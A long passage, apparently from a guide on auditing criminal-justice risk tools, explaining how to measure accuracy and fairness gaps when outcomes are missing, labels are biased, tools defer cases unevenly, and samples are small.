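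Judge assignment can also narrow the limits on accuracy. Rambachan and colleagues build on a result of Manski's that applies to each judge separately. The share of a judge's defendants who would reoffend if released is at least the share who were released and did reoffend, and at most that share plus the share the judge detained. If assignment is random, the true share is the same for all judges, so it must lie inside every judge's range.

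Suppose two judges each hear 250 of group B's deferred cases.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 220 | 80 |
| Released and reoffended | 50 | 10 |
| Detained | 30 | 170 |
| Possible number who would reoffend if all were released | 50 to 80 | 10 to 180 |

The strict judge's range is nearly useless on its own. But if the two caseloads are alike, the strict judge's 250 people must also include between 50 and 80 who would reoffend. Ten of them reoffended after release, so between 40 and 70 of the strict judge's detentions were right. Between 0 and 30 of the lenient judge's detentions were right. For both judges combined, that makes between 40 and 100 of the 200 detentions right, instead of anywhere from 0 to 200.

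Whole-system accuracy for group B is then between 68% and 74%. Even without narrowing group A's range, the gap must be between +3.2 and +11.2 points, so the system is less accurate for group B. With only 250 cases per judge, chance differences between the caseloads would make these limits somewhat less certain.

The result depends on the deferred cases themselves being assigned to judges almost at random. It also requires that judges affect reoffending only by releasing or detaining people. If the lenient judge orders closer supervision for everyone he releases, their reoffending is a poor guide to whether the strict judge's defendants would have reoffended if released. Some judge also has to stay lenient when the tool defers, which may not happen if judges treat a deferral as a warning.

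Some people have no chance of release, whichever judge hears their case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder or for allegedly violating a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for pretrial release. The auditor can learn nothing about these people by comparing judges and should report them separately.

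Another approach, described in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), fills in a bad outcome when several decision-makers consistently reject the same kind of case. This may be reasonable where experts are reliable, but it is risky in an audit for bias. If all the judges share a mistaken belief about group B, the method will count their mistakes as correct decisions.

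### Extending the pattern to a judge who releases everyone

No judge releases everybody, so some outcomes are always missing. To estimate the reoffending rate if everybody were released, an auditor can plot the reoffending rate among the people each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extend the line to 100%.

In the example, the strict judge releases 32% of defendants, and 12.5% of those released reoffend. The lenient judge releases 88%, and 22.7% of those released reoffend. Extending a straight line through these two points to a 100% release rate gives a reoffending rate of about 25%, or about 125 of the 500 people. Sixty of the people released reoffended, so about 65 of the 200 detained would have done so if released. This estimate puts whole-system accuracy for group B at about 70.5%, close to the true 70%.

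*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) applied this idea to bail in New York City. It compared how algorithms treat Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. Because of the missing outcomes, the auditor has to estimate two averages for each race: the share of defendants who would commit misconduct if released, and the share whom the algorithm would release and who would then commit misconduct. The auditor can calculate both error rates from these averages and the algorithm's recommendations, which are known. The paper found that a sophisticated machine learning model and a simple regression both discriminated against Black defendants, although neither had race in its training data.

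In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) then used the same kind of evidence to repair algorithms. They traced the discrimination to inputs that differ systematically between people who would behave alike. Their adjusted algorithms for New York City removed the discrimination and also predicted misconduct more accurately, because they corrected for the missing outcomes.

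The line is least reliable beyond the most lenient judge. If the 30 people that judge detained would all have reoffended, the line should have bent sharply upwards, and group B's accuracy would be 74%. The error is limited here because that judge released 88% of people. If the most lenient judge released only half, the auditor would have to extend the line much further, and curves that fit the observed judges equally well could give very different estimates.

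Judges may also differ in more than strictness. *Multi margin selection in leniency designs* starts from the possibility that they weigh different features of a case. One judge may detain people with drug problems and another people with violent records, while both release 70% of defendants. Different people are then missing from each judge's data, so there may be no single line to extend. Rambachan and colleagues consider it especially unlikely that judges rank defendants the same way and differ only in how many they detain. The limits from comparing caseloads do not require a shared ranking, so an auditor should report them next to any extrapolated figure.

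### Limiting how different detained people can be

If one judge hears every case, or cases are assigned to judges in a way that is far from random, the auditor has to use released people's outcomes to estimate what detained people would have done. The simplest assumption is that detained people would have reoffended, if released, at the same rate as released people with the same recorded facts. Rambachan and colleagues note that earlier methods, including the one in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), depend on this assumption. It can fail because a judge who hears a defendant speak, or knows that a relative has offered him a room, has information that the file may not record.

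Rambachan and colleagues replace this assumption with a limit on how much detained and released people can differ. Among people with recorded facts x, let r(x) be the reoffending rate of those released and d(x) the share detained. The rate for everyone is r(x) + d(x)·δ(x), where δ(x) is the rate detained people would have had if released, minus r(x). The auditor cannot observe δ(x) but can assume a range for it, for example that detained people are at least as likely to reoffend as similar released people and at most twice as likely.

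The table shows this for the worked example, assuming that all deferred cases within a group have the same recorded facts. Among released people, 35% reoffended in group A and 20% in group B.

| Detained people's chance of reoffending, relative to released people's | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 77.9% | 68% | +9.9 points |
| 1 to 2 times | 77.9–78.6% | 68–72% | +5.9 to +10.6 |
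| 1 to 3 times | 77.9–79.2% | 68–76% | +1.9 to +11.2 |
| 1 to 4 times | 77.9–79.2% | 68–80% | −2.1 to +11.2 |

The gap can disappear only if the multiple reaches about 3.5. To deny that the system serves group B worse, someone would have to argue that about 70% of group B's detained people would have reoffended, compared with 20% of those released, and that judges could not pick out the risky people in the same way among group A's defendants. The data can't settle that claim, but debating it is more useful than debating whether missing data "might" matter.

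In the Australian loan data, the bank funded about a third of 372,346 applications. Rambachan and colleagues used some of the funded ones to build a credit score, whose average squared error was 0.169 for people with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest. That disparity could disappear at a multiple of only 1.69. On another measure, how well the score ranked applicants by risk, the two groups barely differed to begin with. An auditor should therefore run this test separately for every measure in the report, including false positive and false negative rates.

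A related outcome that is available for everyone can help set the limit. Rambachan and colleagues cite mortgage researchers who used defaults on other loans. For a pretrial tool, one candidate is arrests after detained people leave jail. Suppose 30% of group B's detained people are arrested in that later period, and among released people, the later record matches the outcome of interest 80% of the time. If it matches as often for detained people, their true rate is within 20 points of 30%, which puts group B's whole-system accuracy between 66% and 74%. But people can lose jobs and housing while in jail, so the later record may match less often for those who were detained.

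*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* discusses filling in the missing outcomes with a predictive model, but an auditor who does this still has to make these choices. The model learns from people whom judges released. If detained people differ from released people in ways the file does not record, the filled-in outcomes will be wrong, yet they will look as precise as real ones.

### Comparing two tools when outcomes are missing

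An auditor who cannot measure a tool's accuracy may still be able to show that a more accurate tool exists. A missing outcome affects two tools equally if they make the same prediction, so the auditor only needs to compare the cases where their predictions differ. Suppose an alternative changes the predictions for 60 people in a group, and the auditor knows the outcomes for 50 of them. If 35 of those changes correct a mistake and 15 introduce one, the alternative makes 20 fewer mistakes among those 50 people. It would still make 10 fewer overall even if the changes for the other 10 people were all mistakes.

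Liu and colleagues develop a general method for such comparisons. They ask whether any possible values of the missing outcomes would make the current tool unbeatable, meaning that no other tool with the same inputs could improve accuracy for one group without reducing fairness or the other group's accuracy. If none would, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Fairness here means that similar shares of each group receive each decision, which an auditor can check without outcomes.

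This matters legally because some anti-discrimination rules depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. Liu and colleagues cite US employment law, under which an otherwise justified selection procedure can be unlawful if such an alternative was available. Their draft is from October 2026, and they are still preparing software and applications to real data.

### When the recorded outcome is not reoffending

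All these methods estimate what the records would have shown if the court had released everyone. They do not correct the records, which contain arrests, convictions and prison sentences rather than offences.

As a stand-in for reoffending, rearrest misses offenders whom the police never catch and includes people they arrest by mistake. Reconviction excludes many mistaken arrests but also misses guilty people whose cases prosecutors drop or cannot prove. Return to prison, which RisCanvi uses, also depends on sentencing, so someone who receives only a fine for a new offence counts as not having reoffended. Measures from later stages make it more certain that an offence took place, but they depend on the decisions of prosecutors and judges as well as police, any of whom may treat groups differently.

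Unequal policing can make a tool seem less accurate for one group when it is equally accurate for both. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods. In both, the tool labels 300 of the reoffenders and 150 of the other 600 people high risk, so it is 75% accurate. If police catch 90% of reoffenders in one neighbourhood and 60% in the other, regardless of the label, the tool's accuracy at predicting rearrest is 73% in the first and 67% in the second. The measured false positive rates are 28% and 36%, although the true rate is 25% in both. The tool looks worse in the second neighbourhood because more of the reoffenders it labelled high risk are never caught, so they are counted as false positives.

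The same policing can hide a real gap in accuracy. If the tool wrongly labelled 210 people as high risk, instead of 150, in the heavily policed neighbourhood, its true accuracy there would fall to 69%. Measured by rearrest, it would be 67% accurate in both places.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out how much undetected reoffending would overturn an audit's conclusion. The evidence they cite suggests that the problem depends on the type of crime. Unequal enforcement does not appear to be a major factor in arrests for violence. But surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

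One method adds "hidden recidivists", people who reoffended without being arrested, to the group that police watch less closely. Suppose police rearrest 400 of 1,000 people, and the tool had labelled 200 of those 400 and 150 of the other 600 high risk. The measured false positive rate is 25% and the false negative rate is 50%. Now suppose 100 of the 600 did reoffend. If the tool labelled all 100 low risk, the actual false positive rate is 30% (150/500) and the false negative rate is 60% (300/500). If it labelled them all high risk, the rates are 10% (50/500) and 40% (200/500). The actual rates fall within these ranges, depending on which people escaped arrest.

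Fogliato and colleagues applied this to the COMPAS data from Broward County, where white defendants had a lower measured false positive rate than Black defendants and a higher false negative rate. To test the common defence of the tool that these differences only reflect different reoffending rates, they assumed that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, enough to make the two groups' true reoffending rates equal. The racial disparities became larger for most ways of dividing those defendants between the high-risk and low-risk labels.

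Counting hidden white reoffenders could not shrink both disparities at once. It would raise the white false positive rate (23%) towards the Black rate only if fewer than 23% of them had a high-risk label, and it would lower the white false negative rate (48%) only if more than 52% did.

Calibration was even more fragile. COMPAS passed a standard statistical test of whether people with the same score are rearrested at similar rates in both racial groups. Twenty hidden white reoffenders, all with a score of 8, would have been enough to make it fail. When Fogliato and colleagues capped the hidden share at about a tenth of reoffenders at each score, 30 were needed.

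Using data on people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006, researchers built a risk score, separate from the state's own tool, that overestimated the risk of rearrest for white people compared with Black people. If just 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the score could have been calibrated for actual reoffending. A developer who corrected the apparent bias against white people might then have biased the score against Black people.

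These figures show how much undetected crime could change the results in the least favourable pattern, and the range is wide. Fogliato and colleagues assume for simplicity that no arrests are mistaken and that the records for Black defendants are complete, although their method works without the second assumption. They suggest that surveys of self-reported offences and studies of wrongful arrests could narrow the range.

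Until such evidence exists for the court in question, an auditor should report results for violent offences separately from those for drug and other minor offences, and state how much undetected reoffending it would take to reverse each finding. An accuracy gap between groups that appears for both rearrest and reconviction is somewhat stronger evidence than a gap in only one of them, but it isn't conclusive, because someone the police never arrest appears in neither record.

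## When one group is deferred more often, how can an auditor tell whether the uncertainty is real?

In the worked example, the tool sends half of group B's cases to judges and only a tenth of group A's. Group B may be harder to predict, or the tool's stated confidence may be too low for its members. To find out which, the auditor can check how often the tool's predictions are right when its stated confidence is low.

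### Innocent and suspect reasons

A group may be deferred more often because the tool's developer had fewer cases from it, in which case the uncertainty is real. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* uses a standard formula that estimates a person's risk as (K + 1)/(N + 2) when K of N similar people reoffended. The estimate is 33% if 1 of 4 similar people reoffended, but 25% if 100 of 400 did. The observed rate is 25% in both cases, but a tool that defers everyone with an estimate between 30% and 70% would defer the first person and label the second low risk. Minorities more often have few similar people in the data. In Adult, a US income dataset, 37% of non-white people belonged to subgroups of 25 or fewer people with identical recorded facts, compared with 9% of white people.

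Missing records can also lead a tool to defer one group more often. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) list several causes of unequal performance, including noisy data and missing information that matters more for some groups. They also observe that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, which would put more of their members in the middle range that a tool leaves to judges.

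Some outcomes are hard to predict even from complete records. If half of one group reoffends and a fifth of another does, more people in the first group will probably have a risk near 50%. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports a similar pattern in education, where models deferred 15–18% of cases for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes the difference to the underlying difficulty of the cases, so it does not treat it as unfair. An auditor can test that explanation by checking whether predictions for the deferred cases are often wrong, as they should be if the cases are difficult.

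The cause of real uncertainty also matters. More data would help if the tool had only four similar cases to compare a person with. It would not help if 50 of 100 people with identical records reoffended, because either prediction would be wrong for half of them.

A badly chosen threshold is a more suspect reason for deferring one group more often. Many people share the same score in a points table, so moving the threshold by one point could defer a large part of one group. An auditor can calculate each group's coverage at several thresholds and ask why the agency chose the one it uses. The auditor should also apply the published rule to the scores and compare the result with the actual list of deferred cases, since a mismatch means someone is making exceptions.

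The tool's confidence may also be wrongly low for one group, by accident or by design. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that avoids openly refusing certain applicants by classing them as "uncertain" and sending them through a burdensome review. Rabanser and Papernot call the deliberate deferral of people an institution would rather not serve "strategic abstention". A provider could lower a tool's stated confidence for chosen people without reducing its accuracy, so an audit that measured only accuracy would miss the change.

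Existing research can suggest what deferral rates to expect. Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement between models on a scale that runs to about 0.5. Their measure differed by just 0.007 between white and non-white defendants in the COMPAS data, but by 0.127 between men and women in an older version of the Adult data. If a vendor said that its tool abstained because of this kind of disagreement, but the tool deferred Black defendants far more often than others on COMPAS-like data, the auditor would have reason to ask why.

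### When deferral is a burden and when it is a protection

The clearest evidence that seeing a judge can be a burden comes from Kentucky, which between 2013 and 2017 phased in automatic release for low-risk people charged with minor offences. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) compared eligible and ineligible people before and after the change. Eligible people spent 42% fewer hours in detention, and the share released within a day rose by 13.7 percentage points from 76%.

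Part of the reduction came from ending money bail, which people had to pay before they could leave jail. But automatic release was faster even than release on unsecured bail, where a person owes nothing unless they break the conditions. Albright attributes that difference to skipping the judge. The program also increased missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points, although the 0.7-point rise in rearrests was not statistically significant.

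Kentucky did not sort people by uncertainty, but in any system whose automatic process can only release people, sending a person to a judge can only leave them worse off. If a tool's high-risk label leads to detention, though, deferral can protect people from a wrong label. In an earlier version of the worked example, the tool would have labelled 250 of group B's 500 deferred people high risk, 125 of them wrongly. Deferral gives those 125 a chance of release, but the 250 people the tool would have labelled low risk face a delay and might be detained.

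An auditor should report how long and where deferred people in each group wait for a decision, and what the tool would have predicted for them. If a hearing takes an extra day to arrange, deferral adds a total of 500 days of waiting for group B and 100 for group A.

### Comparing stated confidence with accuracy

Confidence here is the probability the tool assigns to its own prediction. A tool that estimates a 35% risk and predicts "will not reoffend" is 65% confident. If 80% of its predictions at that confidence are right, the tool is underconfident and may be deferring cases it could have decided.

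Rabanser and colleagues propose checking this on a reference dataset, a set of cases with known outcomes. The auditor runs the tool on every case, including those it would normally defer, and sorts the predictions into bands of similar confidence. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of cases in band m, N is the total number of cases, acc(Bₘ) is the share of predictions in the band that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. The formula does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so an auditor looking for unnecessary deferral should also report accuracy minus confidence for each band. A positive difference means the tool is right more often than its confidence implies.

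In the worked example, the withheld predictions in group B were right 50% of the time. A tool that chooses the more likely of two labels is always at least 50% confident, so this tool was not underconfident about these cases on average. Its uncertainty about them was real, or at least its predictions were as poor as its low confidence implied.

Suppose a second tool has the same coverage and the same accuracy on decided cases, and also defers every case with confidence below 70%.

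| Confidence band | Average confidence | Right, group A | Right, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% (deferred) | 55% | 33 of 60 (55%) | 234 of 300 (78%) |
| 60–70% (deferred) | 65% | 26 of 40 (65%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| 70% or more (decided) | 80% | 720 of 900 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |

The calibration error is zero for group A and 6.9 percentage points (0.3 × 23) for group B. All of group B's error comes from the lowest band, where the tool is right 78% of the time but its confidence is only 55%. If its confidence had matched its accuracy for those 300 people, the tool would have decided their cases, and coverage for group B would have been 80% instead of 50%.

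The auditor needs to calculate calibration error separately for each group. If group A had 10,000 people with the same pattern, the error for everyone together would be only 0.6 points, and the difference in the lowest band would shrink from 23 points to about 8.

An auditor who does not know which people might be affected can check for poor calibration in all the subgroups present in the audit data, rather than in a list chosen beforehand. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a test by Feng and colleagues that does this.

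### Results on income and credit data

Rabanser and colleagues tested the method on neural networks whose confidence they had deliberately lowered for a chosen group. In the Adult data, used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, they chose married people in professional jobs. In the Credit data, used to predict loan repayment, they chose people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan.

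| | Adult | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Affected group's share of the data | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| Accuracy before and after | 85.0%, 84.9% | 91.7%, 91.8% |
| Calibration error before and after | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Error in the affected confidence band | 0.092 | 0.114 |

Accuracy barely changed, so it did not reveal the manipulation. The overall calibration error more than doubled in both datasets, but an auditor might have missed that too. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an overall error of 0.01 to 0.03, because few models are perfectly calibrated. Both manipulated models would pass at 0.03, while even the original Adult model would fail at 0.01. The manipulation was much easier to see in the band that contained the affected people, where the errors were about 9 and 11 percentage points.

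These results are encouraging, but they do not show how often a tool would fail the test if nobody had artificially lowered its confidence. The reported figures leave out the original models' errors in the same bands, and the researchers had calibrated those models before lowering their confidence. A court's tool may never have been well calibrated, which would make an artificial gap harder to detect.

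### Proving the result without revealing the model

A vendor may refuse to let an auditor run its model, saying it is a trade secret. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A false statement will fail the check, even if the party making it cheats.

In the procedure developed by Rabanser and colleagues, the provider first commits to a model, which it then cannot change and the auditor cannot see. The provider runs the model on the reference cases and proves that each stated probability came from the committed model, that each case is in the right band, and that the difference between confidence and accuracy in every band is below a publicly agreed limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed these checks.

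The proof took 0.73 seconds and 4.84 megabytes of communication per case for the Adult model, and 0.42 seconds and 2.79 megabytes for the Credit model. These times come from a laptop that simulated both parties. At the Adult rate, the 2,000 people in the worked example would take about 24 minutes and 10 gigabytes, which most courts could handle. Larger models take far more time and communication. One that estimated age from photographs took 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per case.

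The experiments covered only neural networks, whereas most recidivism tools are much simpler. Proofs also exist for simpler models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a developer trained a decision tree under fairness constraints. In another system, ZkAudit, the provider commits to both the model and its training data, and auditors can then request other calculations on them.

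To compare groups, the provider would have to run the proof separately on each group's cases, because a single run on all cases could hide a problem in a small group. The court would also need to confirm that the committed model is the one it uses, for example by having the provider attach a proof to each live prediction.

If the auditor supplies the reference data, the provider cannot choose cases that make the test easy. The provider can supply its own data more easily, but the auditor then has to trust that the data represent the people the tool is used on. Cryptography can prove that the provider did the calculation correctly, but not that the data were suitable.

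### Where the calibration test can go wrong

The reference data must include enough of the people for whom the tool's confidence may be too low. The Credit test used 9,000 cases, about 190 of them from the affected group, so a random sample of 500 would have contained about 11. Detection became less reliable on every dataset as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the affected people from the reference data.

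The auditor also needs outcomes, which are often missing in the cases that matter most. Suppose judges detained 100 of the 300 people in group B's lowest band, and the second tool's predictions were right for 156 of the 200 they released. Its accuracy across all 300 could be anywhere from 52% to 85%. The stated confidence of 55% falls within that range, so the auditor could not establish that the tool was underconfident without narrowing the range, for instance by comparing lenient and strict judges.

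None of these experiments used recidivism data. Petersen and colleagues did test the calibration of reoffending predictions, using records of 4,652 young people in Catalonia. They compared 41 overlapping groups, each with at least 100 people in the test data, but the results for small groups were too uncertain for reliable conclusions about fairness.

Calibration also tends to look worse than it is in small groups. The formula counts chance differences in either direction as error, so they do not cancel out. Even if a tool is perfectly calibrated at 55%, the average difference is about 8 points in a band of 25 people and less than 1 point in a band of 2,500. Petersen and colleagues developed a version of the measure that corrects for much of this bias.

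Tied scores can also distort measured calibration error. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), a study of tools that detect fake videos, found that subgroups' measured calibration errors fell by a factor of two to four after it corrected how the calculation handled ties. Ties are common in points tables, so an auditor should keep everyone with the same score in the same band.

A tool can fail the test without anyone having been dishonest. It may be poorly calibrated because the population changed after the developer built it, or because the developer checked calibration only for all groups combined. Rabanser and colleagues say that a failure should lead to further investigation and should not by itself count as evidence of manipulation. Whatever the cause, the tool is deferring people it could have handled, and the provider should fix it.

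A tool can also pass the test and still serve a group badly. Petersen and colleagues point out that a model which gives everyone their group's average risk is perfectly calibrated but gives the user almost no information. If half of group B reoffends, such a tool would give everyone in the group a 50% risk, defer all of them and pass. The auditor therefore also needs to measure how well the tool separates people who reoffend from people who do not. Petersen and colleagues use the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Here that chance would be 50%, the same as guessing. If a model with better records or more training data could separate them, the uncertainty comes from this tool, not from the people in group B.

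### When abstention is itself discriminatory

Sargeant and colleagues argue that deferring one group more often may be unlawful under the UK's Equality Act 2010, even if the tool's uncertainty is real. They doubt it would be direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Uncertainty depends on many things, including data quality and sample size, so it is not a close enough stand-in for race or sex.

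Indirect discrimination is more plausible. A rule that applies to everyone can still be unlawful if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that the abstention threshold is such a rule, and that being sent more often into a less consistent decision process is a disadvantage. Reducing mistakes is a legitimate aim, but the body using the tool would need evidence that unaided judges make fewer mistakes. It would also need to explain why it could not use a less discriminatory alternative, such as recalibrating the tool.

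The calibration test matters because, as Sargeant and colleagues argue, a claim is stronger if the higher deferral rate comes from poor calibration that the developer could have corrected. A public body may also break the law by failing to check for bias. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, and the claimant did not have to prove that it was.

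Sargeant and colleagues propose "selective friction" instead, in which the judge sees every prediction and uncertain ones carry a yellow flag. This keeps everyone in the same process and gives the judge whatever information the prediction contains. They also mention separate thresholds for each group, but a threshold that depended explicitly on race could amount to direct discrimination, which generally has no justification defence.

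A judge who sees a yellow flag may still follow an uncertain high-risk prediction, or may take the flag as a reason to reject a favourable one. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about the second outcome, because the person would have done better if the judge had followed the tool. They note that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires written warnings with COMPAS reports at sentencing, but doubt that such warnings make judges much more sceptical. If flags led to biased decisions in practice, this alternative could be unlawful too. They recommend recording the tool's uncertainty, whether it raised a flag, and the judge's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing.

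The case for abstention is that an unreliable prediction may be worse than none. Cooper and colleagues argue that abstaining unevenly is better than making more inaccurate and arbitrary predictions about one group. On their older Adult dataset, the error rate was close to 40% where their method abstained and 8% elsewhere. A judge who saw the less reliable predictions might give them too much weight, even if they were flagged. Sargeant and colleagues themselves accept that an unaided human decision is the normal starting point in criminal justice, so a deferred defendant gets the kind of decision that everyone received before the tool existed.

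That defence is strongest when the withheld predictions are poor, the provider cannot readily improve them, and judges do better without a long delay. In the worked example, the tool would have been right in half of group B's deferred cases and judges were right in 60%, so abstention is defensible if hearings are prompt. The second tool would have been right in 364 of the 500 deferred cases, or 73%. If judges were still right in only 60%, the tool's underconfidence would give group B slower and less accurate decisions, and recalibrating it would be an obvious alternative to deferring those cases.

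## How many cases does an audit need?

In the worked example, the tool was right in 80% of decided cases in both groups, so the measured gap is zero. But another 2,000 people from the same court would give slightly different percentages, so the true gap may be a few percentage points in either direction. Abstention widens that uncertainty because it leaves the auditor with fewer decided cases.

If the tool's accuracy on decided cases is p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, and the groups have n₁ and n₂ decided cases, the 95% margin of error for the gap is

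1.96 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

With 900 decided cases in group A and 500 in group B, the margin of error is about 4.4 points. If the tool had decided all 1,000 cases in each group with the same accuracy, the margin would have been 3.5 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from group B, whose cases the tool defers more often. Even unlimited group A cases would only reduce the margin to 3.5 points.

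### Planning the size of the sample

Before collecting data, an auditor can work out how many cases it would take to detect a gap that matters. The usual aim is 80% power, which means that if the gap exists, the audit has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With equal numbers of decided cases in the two groups, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

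The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For accuracies of 80% and 75%, the term in square brackets is 0.3475 and the squared gap is 0.0025, so n is about 1,090 decided cases per group. If the tool defers half of a group's cases, the auditor has to collect about 2,180 cases from that group to get 1,090 decided ones.

| Gap to detect | Decided cases per group | All cases, if the tool defers 10% | All cases, if it defers 50% |
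|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: 80% against 70% | 290 | 320 | 580 |
| Accuracy: 80% against 75% | 1,090 | 1,210 | 2,180 |
| Accuracy: 80% against 77% | 2,940 | 3,270 | 5,880 |
| False positive rate: 25% against 30% | 2,500 | 2,770 | 4,990 |

Detecting a 5-point gap in false positive rates takes more than twice as many cases as detecting the same gap in accuracy, because the false positive rate uses only people who did not reoffend. The table assumes that they make up half of the decided cases. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, calculates the smallest detectable gap in true positive rates from the number of positive cases in the smallest group. For false positive rates, the smallest detectable gap is (1.96 + 0.84)·√(2p(1 − p)/m), where p is the rate and m is the number of non-reoffenders in the smallest group. If 250 of group B's 500 decided people did not reoffend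 and the rate is about 30%, the audit can reliably detect only gaps of about 11.5 points or more. Detentions reduce the number of usable cases further, because it is unknown whether the detained people would have reoffended.

A comparison between groups may use very few cases. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) bases one comparison of true positive rates by race on 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in the other, and some patients account for more than one. Court records can also include several cases from the same person. Three cases from one person are not three independent pieces of evidence, so the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

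### Showing that a gap is small

An audit that finds no significant gap may have been too small. If the tool were 80% accurate for group A and 75% for group B, an audit with 900 and 500 decided cases would miss the difference about 43% of the time. With 100,000 cases per group, by contrast, even a gap of half a point would be statistically significant, though few people would call the tool unfair because of it.

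In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) argue that a significance test can't provide positive evidence of fairness. They recommend equivalence testing, which comes from drug regulation, where companies have to show that two medicines are equivalent. The auditor sets a tolerance in advance, and the firm passes only if the data show that the gap is within that tolerance. Their procedure has three possible verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information.

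A simple method compares the 95% interval for the gap with the tolerance. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a vendor's account of how it checks software for approving medical treatment, uses a tolerance of 5 percentage points in either direction. Any gap is negligible if the whole interval is inside the tolerance, and meaningful if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise, the data are inconclusive.

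In the worked example, the interval runs from −4.4 to +4.4 points, so the tool passes at a tolerance of 5 points, but the result is inconclusive at 3. The tool passes at 5 only because the measured gap is almost exactly zero; a measured gap of 1 point would have extended the interval to 5.4. With this many cases, a tool with no true gap would pass at 5 points only about 22% of the time. To give such a tool an 80% chance of passing, the auditor would need about 1,350 decided cases per group at a tolerance of 5 points, and about 3,740 at 3 points. If the true gap were 2 points, the same chance of passing at 5 points would require about 2,900 cases per group.

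Verdicts near the tolerance can also change for reasons unrelated to sampling. *Same Model, Different People* reran audits of the same models under different numerical settings. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the 5-point criterion, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did.

Collecting more cases would not reduce the uncertainty from outcomes that can't be observed because the defendant was detained. In the worked example, these missing outcomes left a range of −6.8 to +15.2 points for the gap in whole-system accuracy, which is too wide to pass at a 5-point tolerance.

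### Certifying a violation or raising an alert

An auditor who wants to prove that a tool breaks a rule needs a different test from one who wants early warning of trouble. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) develop both in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*. In *violation certification*, the auditor declares a violation only on strong evidence. In large samples, the chance of a false declaration is 5% if the true gap equals the tolerance, and falls towards zero if the gap is smaller. In *sensitivity screening*, the auditor accepts more false alerts in order to miss fewer violations. With the settings used in their simulations, the more sensitive of their two screening tests raises an alert about 13% of the time when the gap equals the tolerance.

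Screening also has a false alert rate of 5% when the gap is well inside the tolerance, or even zero. The design has this drawback because one component of the test compares two halves of the same group, and the result of that comparison is pure chance whatever the gap is. An alert should therefore lead to a closer look at the data, and Tang and colleagues warn against treating it as a formal finding.

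When the tests were applied to COMPAS, African-American defendants labelled high risk went on to reoffend more often than white defendants given the same label, so the label was right more often for them. At the 90% level, the certified difference was at least 2.51 points. That is a violation if the tolerance is 1 point, but with a tolerance of 3 points neither certification nor screening shows one. Because the same data can support either verdict, someone has to set and justify the tolerance before seeing the results.

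The figure of 2.51 is probably too high. Tang and colleagues estimate the rate for white defendants from the same data, but their method assumes that the estimate's error is negligible. In an earlier analysis, Cherian and Candès re-estimated that rate each time they resampled the data and got a lower limit of 1.87 points.

### Checking the evidence as it arrives

The formulas above assume that the auditor fixes the number of cases in advance and tests once. Testing early and continuing if the result is unclear raises the false alarm rate. If the auditor runs an ordinary 5% test at five equally spaced points during data collection, a tool with no accuracy gap between groups will fail at least one test about 14% of the time.

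Sequential tests allow the auditor to check for a gap after every case. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes one as a game in which a sceptic bets that the tool is unfair. To apply it to accuracy, the auditor takes one case that the tool decided from each group at a time. Suppose the sceptic starts with $1 and bets a fifth of her money each round that the tool is more accurate for group A. If the tool is right about the person from group A and wrong about the one from group B, her money grows by 20%. If the reverse happens, she loses 20%, and otherwise nothing changes. If the tool is equally accurate for both groups, she can't expect to make money, and the chance that she ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore stop and report a gap as soon as she reaches $20. The sceptic can also change the size and direction of her bets between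 rounds, based on earlier results.

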